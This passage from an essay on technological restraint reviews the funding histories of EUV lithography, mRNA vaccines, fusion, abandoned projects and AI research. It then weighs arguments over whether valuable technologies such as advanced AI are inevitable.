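Suppose research costs $20 million a year and takes five years on average to succeed, so it breaks even when the patent would sell for $100 million. Under Weeds's formula, the firm should stop whenever the patent would sell for less than about $141 million, assuming a 5 percent interest rate, a patent value that fluctuates by 20 percent a year and no cost of stopping or restarting. If restarting costs are high or discovery is very slow, Dixit's result applies again, and firms continue longer than the textbook rule recommends. The model leaves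 out competitors, so it ignores the risk that a rival may win the patent while the firm has paused.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses wavelengths so short that air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. The first experiments took place in 1981, and the first consumer products appeared in 2019.

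*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes the funding between those dates. When researchers at Bell Labs asked the American government for support in 1986, the reviewers said that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. The Department of Energy later paid for work at its national laboratories, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography over 14 years. Intel approved $200 million of its own money in 1992.

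The Department of Energy ended its EUV programme in the budget cuts of the 1990s, just as the work was becoming more expensive. Intel paid to keep the researchers together and in 1997 formed a consortium that committed $250 million to the laboratories. After the dot-com crash, when chip sales fell by about a third, Intel also used its profits from personal computers to support suppliers, including with $20 million for Cymer, a maker of EUV light sources.

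The consortium hoped to have a machine on the factory floor in 2004. Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch machine maker ASML in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006. *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the project (Hofman, 2022), quotes him admitting that he was 13 years out. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a 13-year delay cuts a payoff's present value by 71 percent. Many investors would not have funded the project if they had known the true date at the start.

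ASML could afford the delay in EUV because it had other machines to sell. Its PAS 5500, launched in the 1990s, won the customers ASML needed to make a profit. Engineers also kept finding ways to print finer circuits with the older deep ultraviolet machines, which made EUV less urgent but gave ASML products to sell in the meantime. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company put more than €6 billion into EUV research over 17 years.

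Even so, ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 it turned to its customers for funding. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC promised €1.38 billion for research over five years and took a 23 percent stake in the company. ASML (2012) announced that Samsung would contribute €276 million to research and pay €503 million for shares. Chipmakers expected to gain from better machines whoever built them, so the deal let ASML fund research with value it could not have captured alone.

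Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, even though the two companies had led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s and had help from Japanese government programmes. VerWey also reports that an industry task force in 1997 ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing methods. The three ranked above it also had serious backers, but chipmakers adopted none of them. Looking only at EUV, the method that succeeded, makes persistence seem wiser than it was on average.

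### Messenger RNA vaccines

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin reported in 1990 that mice injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded. The first mRNA vaccines reached the public thirty years later.

Injected RNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó, who worked on the problem at the University of Pennsylvania, could not win grants for it, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and her colleague Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Few people took notice at the time, but the finding earned them a Nobel Prize in 2023.

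Private investors put in money once there was a method that might yield many products. BioNTech, founded in Germany in 2008, began with about €150 million from the billionaire brothers Thomas and Andreas Strüngmann. The American company Moderna, founded in 2010, received up to $25 million from DARPA in 2013 and $240 million that year from the drug company AstraZeneca, which wanted first rights to some of its drugs. Moderna raised about $600 million more when it listed on the stock market in 2018. By the end of 2019 it had lost about $1.5 billion and had no products on sale.

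Covid-19 then raised the value of the technology within weeks. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the trials took months instead of years because so many volunteers were exposed to the virus. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US Public Investment in Development of mRNA Covid-19 Vaccines*, counted $337 million of American public money before the pandemic and $31.6 billion after it began, with nearly all of the larger sum spent on buying vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech's partner, sold about $37 billion of their vaccine in 2021.

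Most of the private investors had been hoping to profit from cancer treatments and other drugs, not from a pandemic. If the pandemic had come ten years later, some of these companies might have run out of money first. In August 2025, despite the success of the mRNA vaccines, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It said that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim that is disputed.

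### Fusion energy

Fusion reactors would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. In 2022, a fuel pellet at the National Ignition Facility in California first released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it. That facility exists mainly to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, so part of the research money was not meant for producing electricity.

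The largest public project is ITER, an experimental reactor in France that seven partners agreed in 2006 to build and that is due to begin research in the 2030s. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* puts the European Union's spending on its share of ITER at €6.8 billion. A treaty between many governments helps a project last because no single finance minister can cancel it, but it also makes the project slow to change course.

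Private investors came late to fusion. Fusion companies raised a little over $1.8 billion between the 1990s and 2021, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing the industry association's running total to $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. In August 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) calls this the industry's largest single round since the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021.

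Commonwealth raises its money in stages. It tested a powerful new magnet in September 2021, before the $1.8 billion round, and is using later funding to finish SPARC, a demonstration reactor. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that SPARC is about 80 percent complete. Investors would have to find the much larger sums for power plants only if SPARC works.

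Private money does not seem to have dominated fusion funding through 2025, although Andrew Holland, the head of the industry association, says it does now. *F4E publishes the first Global Fusion Energy Trends report* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the European agency that manages the EU's part of ITER, puts fusion funding in the EU, China, Japan, Britain and the United States at more than €20 billion between 2022 and 2025. Private capital made up about a third of the American total of €7.38 billion, and public money made up €5.45 billion of China's €6.94 billion.

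Five fusion companies have contracts or similar commitments from customers including Microsoft and Google to buy their output. These commitments show that there are buyers if the reactors work, but Fusion for Energy notes that no operating device has yet reached the plasma performance and duration that a power plant would need.

The forecasts have hardly changed. In 2021 more than two-thirds of the companies surveyed expected fusion power on the grid in the 2030s, and in 2026, 71 percent expected it by then. All of them need to raise money, so their optimism is weak evidence. The date matters to investors because, to return 10 percent a year on $14.24 billion, the companies would have to be worth about $45 billion if they succeeded in 2038 but about $364 billion if they succeeded only in 2060.

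### Three projects that were dropped

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The Reagan administration approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had reached about $11 billion, and Japan had not made the contributions that were hoped for. Congress was worried about the deficit and was also paying for a space station, and national prestige mattered less now that the Cold War was over. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the builders had spent about $2 billion and dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel.

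The Superconducting Super Collider was valuable to physicists when Congress dropped it in 1993, and few of them doubted that it would work. Its economic value was slight or at least unknowable, and nobody expected to sell its findings. Finishing it would have cost about $9 billion more, which was the right figure to weigh because the $2 billion already spent was lost either way. The next year CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved a partial substitute, the Large Hadron Collider, which reused an existing tunnel and where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Physicists still lost something, since that machine collides particles at about a third of the energy planned for Texas, but legislators were trying to save money and had no objection to the knowledge.

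A nuclear-powered bomber could have stayed in the air for days, and the United States spent about $1 billion trying to develop one between 1946 and 1961. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and a converted B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, although its ordinary engines powered it. The shielding needed to protect the crew weighed too much, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped keep the programme going, especially after an American magazine wrongly reported in 1958 that the Soviets were already flying such a bomber.

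President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered bomber programme in March 1961 because a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then long-range missiles could reach the same targets and tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in flight, so the aircraft had lost most of its value. This makes the programme a weak example of restraint, although it appears on Maas's list of untaken paths.

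A related idea has since returned, much as Dixit's model would predict. The United States also worked on a nuclear-powered missile and dropped it in 1964. Russia revealed one of its own in 2018, which it presented as a way around American missile defences, and said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. A missile has no crew to shield from radiation, and the new defences had given Russia a use for one.

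OGAS, the Soviet computer network on Maas's list, is the hardest of the three to judge. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began promoting it in 1962. He wanted to connect a centre in Moscow to some 200 regional centres and about 20,000 local terminals, so planners could track factory output and adjust the plan as they went. He estimated it would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and return 100 billion.

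The Politburo considered the plan in October 1970, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. The leadership approved a weaker version in which ministries built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) attributes the failure to self-interested officials and rivalry among ministries. A ministry that shared accurate figures would have lost control over its budget and over how it explained poor results.

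The Soviet state turned down a project that Glushkov estimated would bring a fivefold return, but he was its chief advocate, and faster computers would not have stopped managers from reporting false figures. The case shows that a project can promise a country a great deal and still fail because the people who must consent to it would lose by it. A low capture share has the same effect on a private firm. The case has little to do with principled refusal, because nobody in the leadership objected to networked computers as such.

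### Artificial intelligence, dropped and resumed

AI research has been both dropped and sustained. In the 1950s and 1960s the American military paid for much of the early work with few conditions, and leading researchers promised machines of human ability within a generation. A government committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it largely stopped. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI in 1973, and the government then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. DARPA, which Congress had told to favour work with a clear military use, cut its AI grants in the same years.

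Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. It aimed to build a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the initiative's cost at about $1 billion over ten years.

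Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. That year Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, who doubted that AI was close to a breakthrough, sharply cut its funding. The initiative faded out by 1993 without producing thinking machines, and the agency turned to high-performance computing. Some of the work was useful, however. The military used an AI scheduling program to plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA's director later said that this alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI.

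DARPA dropped the driverless vehicle in the late 1980s because computers were too slow and the software too fragile. In 2004 it held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none finished. A year later, five completed a similar course. The goal had not changed since the 1980s, but cheaper sensors and faster processors had raised the chance of success.

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, took even longer to succeed. The US Navy funded early versions in the 1950s. Interest collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that the simplest kind could not learn some basic patterns. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a method for training several layers at once, but later faded again.

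Early commercial use, largely public funding and hardware developed for another market all helped keep neural network research going. Bell Labs developed networks that read handwriting, and by around 2000 banks were using them on a substantial share of American cheques. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a largely public funder, paid for a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton when few other funders were interested. Video gamers' purchases funded the development of fast graphics chips. In 2012 Hinton and two students trained a network on two of those chips and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large technology companies began to invest within months.

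The AI winters show that a small effort can keep a technology alive through a period of dormancy. A few dozen researchers with modest grants kept working on neural networks until the technology was worth billions, so a collapse in funding is a poor substitute for a decision to stop.

### The present boom

Spending on AI is now far higher than in any earlier phase. In October 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies would spend $957 billion on capital investment in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* lists the companies as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast little more than half as much for 2026 for the same companies,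 excluding ByteDance.

Some of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more machines. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by over 90 percent in 2027 but shipments by only about 36 percent, so the average server would cost around 40 percent more. Memory chips are the main reason. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), an August forecast, projects that total spending will grow by 50 percent in 2027 and that memory's share will rise from 47 percent to 68 percent. On those figures, memory would account for all of the growth, and spending on everything else would fall by about a tenth.

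Revenue is growing quickly from a much smaller base. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies, rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The nine cloud companies are spending about nine times that amount, but the comparison is rough because they have AI revenue of their own, not all of their spending is on AI, and the two AI companies pay much of their revenue to cloud providers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

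A fairer comparison spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. If everything bought in 2026 lasted five years and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the $957 billion would have to bring in about $250 billion a year after running costs. The purchases planned for 2027 would raise the required amount by roughly $400 billion a year. Buildings and power lines last longer than five years, which lowers the required amount. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled again, it would reach about $370 billion, but they would still have to pay for electricity, staff and computing. The investment can pay off only if growth that is already among the fastest in business history continues for several more years.

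The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings of Stanford doubt that spending on AI will pay off. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that they found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large technology companies have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI. She also reports that these companies would need to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. That cannot be literally right, because tripling revenue ten times would multiply it by 59,049 and take it far beyond world output. The gap is a more useful figure, though a gap is normal while a company is still building. Goldman Sachs also found that AI revenue was below the break-even level, but was more optimistic about the eventual return.

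For now the AI boom has every kind of support that people running long projects look for. AI companies sell each model while they train the next, rich firms pay for data centres out of advertising and software profits, and investors provide new money in rounds. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). But the chips lose their value after about five years, so these investors cannot wait as long as ASML's did. A data centre that stood idle for five years would need new chips, whereas the tracks left by bankrupt nineteenth-century railway companies remained usable for decades.

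Analysts do not expect spending to fall soon. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers a different group of companies, shows spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying near that level until 2030. If investors lost patience before then, AI would enter another dormant period, probably shorter than the last because it already has paying customers. Cummings himself expects AI to eventually make trillions of dollars in profits and doubts only that they will come soon enough for the people now paying for it.

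## The argument that a valuable technology will be built sooner or later

Funders dropped neural networks more than once, and each time someone took them up again. Some writers think that people can likewise refuse any sufficiently promising technology for a while, but that somebody will eventually build it.

### Two versions of the argument

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a cautious version of this argument, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will one day acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

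The condition concerns research as a whole, so the conjecture still covers a civilisation that bans a single technology but continues its other research. It would not cover one that gave up science altogether. Bostrom expects general progress to make up for the neglect of any one line of work. Such progress may open an indirect route to the same capability, or it may improve tools and knowledge so much that even a tiny direct effort succeeds. If a government had banned work on small drones in 2000, for example, phone makers would still have developed the light batteries, cameras and motion sensors that drones need.

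The conjecture gives no dates, and Bostrom notes that people may acquire a capability and never use it. He also says he could be wrong if a capability is physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people could develop one but never do, even though research continues. A permanent halt would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that permanent halts are impossible is assuming the conclusion.

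Bostrom's definition of technology is broad enough to include institutions. If institutions that reliably enforce a ban are possible, the conjecture implies that people will eventually have those too.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*, claiming that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks someone could accept his view and still believe that the Industrial Revolution would have come at another time, or not at all, if history were re-run. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil gain if readers believe them, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

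The argument in the Mechanize essay has five steps:

1. People make an invention soon after its prerequisites exist, often in several places at once.
2. Societies that have had no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. People can restrain a technology that has a good substitute or brings its advantages slowly, but not one that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".
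4. AI that can replace human workers offers such advantages, and nothing else does.
5. People may therefore delay or regulate this AI, but they cannot forgo it.

### Simultaneous discovery

Barnett and colleagues conclude from cases of near-simultaneous invention that inventions appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Engineers in Germany and Britain ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

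The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person has made. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many findings unpublished when he died, and other people later made the same discoveries, so his genius can't explain them.

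But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, set two conditions for discoveries to become almost inevitable. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a good number of researchers must have turned their attention to the problem, because society needs an answer or because their own science has led them to it. Barnett and colleagues keep the first condition but leave out the second. Merton also wrote that scientists who make the same discovery far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". A ban, a taboo or a loss of funding could change those forces in many places at once.

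Suppose ten teams are working separately on an invention, and each has a 20 percent chance of making it within ten years. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 89 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 62 percent, so simultaneous discovery would be common. If five teams quit, the chance of at least one success drops only to 67 percent. It drops to 20 percent if nine quit and to zero if all ten do. The history of simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one inventor, company or country that holds back alone changes little, but it cannot show what would happen if everybody stopped looking, because it includes only things that people went on to discover.

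Critics of determinism sometimes point to individuals who changed history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. His case is better evidence about the use of weapons than about their development. His decision mattered so much because nobody could have undone a wrong one, whereas if one engineer declines to invent the telephone, others still can.

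Determinists can add that the number of possible inventors tends to grow. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind and studied technological determinism for his doctorate, explained why in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make the ideas useful. If they hadn't, computing would eventually have become so cheap that any doctoral student could have found the ideas by experimenting. A breakthrough is therefore likely to come within a limited period. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

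*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, gives a different account of the same history. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users, so he also has a commercial interest in the dispute. He points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start, and the company released ChatGPT even though most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer.

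The choices probably sped up development, but a difference of decades is hard to believe, because falling computing costs would have led other people to make similar choices. Drago could have made a stronger argument about computing itself. Chips became cheap because gamers and later investors paid for their development, and a government that controlled the hardware could have delayed the technology for longer.

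Inventors have also overlooked opportunities for a very long time. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and Drago notes that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases contradict the claim that valuable technologies are invented quickly, but not that they are invented eventually. They are also weaker evidence about the present, because millions of people now work full-time on finding new technologies and would be unlikely to miss such an obvious improvement for long.

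### Societies that developed apart

The peoples of the Americas and Europe had been separated for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless shared things such as irrigation, cities built on grids, currency and officials who collected taxes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face the same problems end up with the same technologies.

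Drago responds with the example of the wheel, which the Mechanize essay cites as a case of convergence. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but had no carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but used no wheeled vehicles on them. The usual explanation is that these peoples had no oxen or horses to pull carts. Drago objects that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who kept llamas, loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of using carts.

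A determinist can fairly answer that the wheel is worth less to people without draft animals or in steep mountains. But if local animals and terrain determine which technologies are worth having, societies will not develop them in roughly the same order. The Incas ruled millions of people without conventional writing and kept their records on knotted cords. People in Australia lived largely apart from the rest of the world for far longer than the Aztecs had, and they had no metalworking, writing or cities.

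There are also few independent cases, because most societies in Europe, Asia and North Africa learned writing and metalworking from their neighbours. Their similarities therefore reflect contact as well as common problems. Drago adds that states never arose in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, where groups did not face the kind of competition that produced them elsewhere. Drago's point is a good objection to the idea of a fixed sequence, but it supports the idea that competition drives the adoption of technology.

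Above all, the Aztecs are not known to have considered carts and rejected them for fear of the consequences. The comparison between isolated societies is about what people invent independently and offers little evidence about whether a deliberate refusal can last.

### Bans that failed

The Mechanize argument depends mostly on its third step. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restrained nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do much the same job. They also accept that nobody has developed human cloning, but expect that it would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built despite efforts to stop them.

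They give three more examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for officials, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

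In all three cases the authorities wanted the technology themselves. The monarchies had their own printers, British mills ran on the machines, and American agencies depended on strong encryption. These governments were trying to keep a technology they valued from other people, which is different from agreeing to do without it. The examples show how easily designs leak when somebody outside the ban wants them, and that would be a problem for any halt. Even so, controls can last a long time. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries, although foreign merchants knew how much silk was worth.

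The exceptions for substitutes and slow advantages make economic sense because in both cases a society has little incentive to build the technology. A technology is worth only what it adds to the next best option, and an advantage 50 years away is worth little today after discounting.

Drago objects that the exceptions narrow the essay's claim from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. He is right, but the narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to support the conclusion about AI if AI offers such an advantage.

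His best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised them until they could. A society that wants to give up a technology can therefore pay to develop a substitute first. This is consistent with the Mechanize essay, which says that a technology is easy to restrain once a good alternative is available.

Differential technological development means developing the safer technology before the dangerous one. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. He considers the idea very important but doubts that it is often practical. It requires someone to find two workable technical paths that others are not already pursuing, and then predict the effects of each. Anyone who could reliably find even one such path could build a very successful business.

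The part of the argument about AI assumes that a machine can in principle perform any task, so a country without advanced AI would soon fall far behind. But that assumption doesn't establish how quickly the advantage would come, or whether the people in a country with advanced AI would gain from it. Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. He and his colleagues expect the wealth from automation to be shared widely enough for most people to live better anyway. Voters who didn't trust that prediction could reasonably want to stop developing AI, even if they believed every figure about growth.

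### What would count against the claim

Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. Its defenders can count any technology that people build as confirmation, and say that any technology people give up must not have had a decisive advantage. This is a real risk because Barnett and colleagues never define "quick" or "overwhelming", so they could decide afterwards which cases count, and almost no evidence would refute the rule. Barnett's own treatment of nuclear power is an example. In 2023 he cited it as a precedent for a pause on AI that might become indefinite, but in 2025 he and his colleagues set it aside because substitutes exist. He may have had good reasons to change his mind.

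The solution, as with telling restraint from dormancy, is to judge each case by what people expected at the time. In a clear counterexample, at least two rivals could afford to build the technology, and their own officials expected a large military or economic gain within about ten years and knew of no substitute, yet all the rivals held back for fifty years. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but anyone testing the claim should fix them in advance. One such case would refute the statement that efforts to prevent these technologies will fail, and several would reduce it to a tendency. A fair test would also count the cases in which rivals met the same conditions and went ahead.

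No such test can refute Bostrom's conjecture, because people could refuse a technology for a thousand years and still build it in the next thousand.

Maas thinks that people who look for counterexamples will find too few. Failures of arms control are famous, but weapons that were planned and never built get little attention. Governments keep some records secret, and officials may have rejected other ideas so early that historians don't know they were ever considered. Suppose that governments considered 100 promising weapons, built 80 and refused 20, and that historians know about all 80 but only 4 of the refusals. Historians would then estimate that governments refuse about 5 percent of such weapons, when the true figure is 20 percent.

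This is a good reason to treat the known cases as a minimum, but it does not show how many are missing, and many forgotten projects were surely forgotten because they were bad ideas. A determinist can also reply that the cases needed to refute the narrower claim are the least likely to be forgotten. If several rival states had each expected an overwhelming advantage from the same weapon, their spies would have been watching one another, and some trace would probably have survived.

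Maas observes that past restraint was often easier because the technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, because a single institution controlled it, or because the public was averse to it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, and he does not claim that his cases show restraint to be easy.

### Competition between groups

Technological determinism covers several beliefs, which Dafoe separates in a typology. The strongest is that technology has a direction of its own and people merely serve it. He associates this view with older writers such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford. Later sociologists, known as social constructivists, studied closely how people had designed bicycles and aircraft. They found rival visions and dead ends, and dismissed the idea that technology could act by itself.

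Other forms are milder. People can use technology for political ends, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Large systems also gather momentum because of the money and expertise invested in them. American cities that spread out to suit the car, for example, are now hard to serve with other kinds of transport. Inventions also often have consequences nobody intended, so history may not follow a plan or a fixed path.

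Dafoe's own theory is that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt technology. He is responding to an old saying that technology only opens a door and forces nobody to go through it. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others come under pressure to do the same, and those that refuse may lose their resources or independence to that group.

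His theory also explains why historians disagree. Wars are rare in any one engineer's life, so a historian who studies a design office closely will find people making choices. Over several centuries, though, wars and bankruptcies remove many of the societies and firms that chose badly. People also anticipate this pressure and adapt before they lose a war or go bankrupt, so competition can shape decisions without any fighting.

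Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. He says the Japanese lost the technology, which is an exaggeration, because gunsmiths continued to make small numbers of matchlocks. But Japan did fall far behind the West in weapons and stayed behind for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years a revolution had begun to modernise the country.

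The Japanese case only partly supports determinism. Japan could not keep limiting a valuable weapon once better-armed foreigners reached its shores, but it had done so for two centuries, a delay that nobody planning in 1650 would have called a failure. The sea and the limited interest of other powers had protected it during that time.

Competition does not force every group to adopt every useful technology. Most Amish communities in the United States do without cars, which they can do because American law protects their land and nobody wants to conquer them. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined in the modern era and that the world now shares more of a common culture, and both changes may give countries more freedom to choose. He also places the environment above military and economic competition, since a society can defeat its rivals and then ruin the land it depends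 on. This kind of selection cannot protect humanity from a technology that could destroy every society at once, because no society would survive to do better.

The evidence supports Dafoe's version much better than the claim that humanity will build the same things in the same order whatever it decides. Simultaneous discovery shows that other inventors will usually replace one who drops out, and Japan shows what can happen to a country that falls behind armed rivals. Both are evidence against giving up a decisive technology alone, but much weaker evidence against giving it up together, because the pressure Dafoe describes begins only when some group goes ahead.

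### Sooner or later

Even if every joint refusal to build a technology eventually broke down, the timing would still matter. Barnett and colleagues say that people can only choose between hastening full automation and waiting for others to bring it about, which concedes that people's choices affect the date. Bostrom goes further and says that the results of acquiring every important capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force when they do.

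Drago thinks the recruitment notice shows that the founders of Mechanize don't really believe in inevitability, because if they did, they would have no need to hire anyone. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and also wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison is unfair, since someone can consistently believe that a thing is bound to happen and want it to happen sooner. But they would then have to show that sooner is better, even if full automation were certain to come, because a later arrival might leave more time to prepare. Barnett and colleagues argue briefly that sooner is better, pointing to new medical cures and great material wealth.

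The belief that no halt can last forever often relies on the idea that even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over time. If a halt has a constant 1 percent risk of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. But eventual collapse is certain only if the risk stays high enough. If the risk started at 1 percent and shrank by 3 percent of its level each year, the halt would have about a 72 percent chance of lasting forever.

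Whether the risk would fall depends partly on how well people learn to cooperate, and the Mechanize essay treats that ability as roughly fixed. Critics reply that humanity could get better at cooperating and could then choose among technologies in a way that past societies could not. The determinist's best answer is that cooperation may develop too slowly. European states fought one another for centuries before they built the institutions that now make war between most of them unlikely, and a technology that offers a quick advantage could arrive long before the world had built anything comparable.

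## Valuable technologies that were held back

AI Impacts set up its project on resisted technological temptations to look for cases where people wanted a valuable technology, could have had it and did without it. Such cases would be evidence against the claim that valuable technologies always get built. The project includes restraint motivated by ethical objections, by risks to strangers, or by dangers that the decision-maker does not believe in. For example, a minister who thinks reactors are safe but closes them because voters are afraid would count.

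*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, covers the three cases finished so far: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts found candidate cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work, then chose promising ones to study. Its longer list includes others it has not investigated, such as airships, fracking, genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of humans.

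The group picked cases that looked like refusals, so the cases can show that refusal happens but not how often. Nobody counted the equally tempting technologies that people went on to develop. The refusals are also partial, since about thirty countries still run nuclear reactors and researchers have conducted dozens of trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

### Nuclear power

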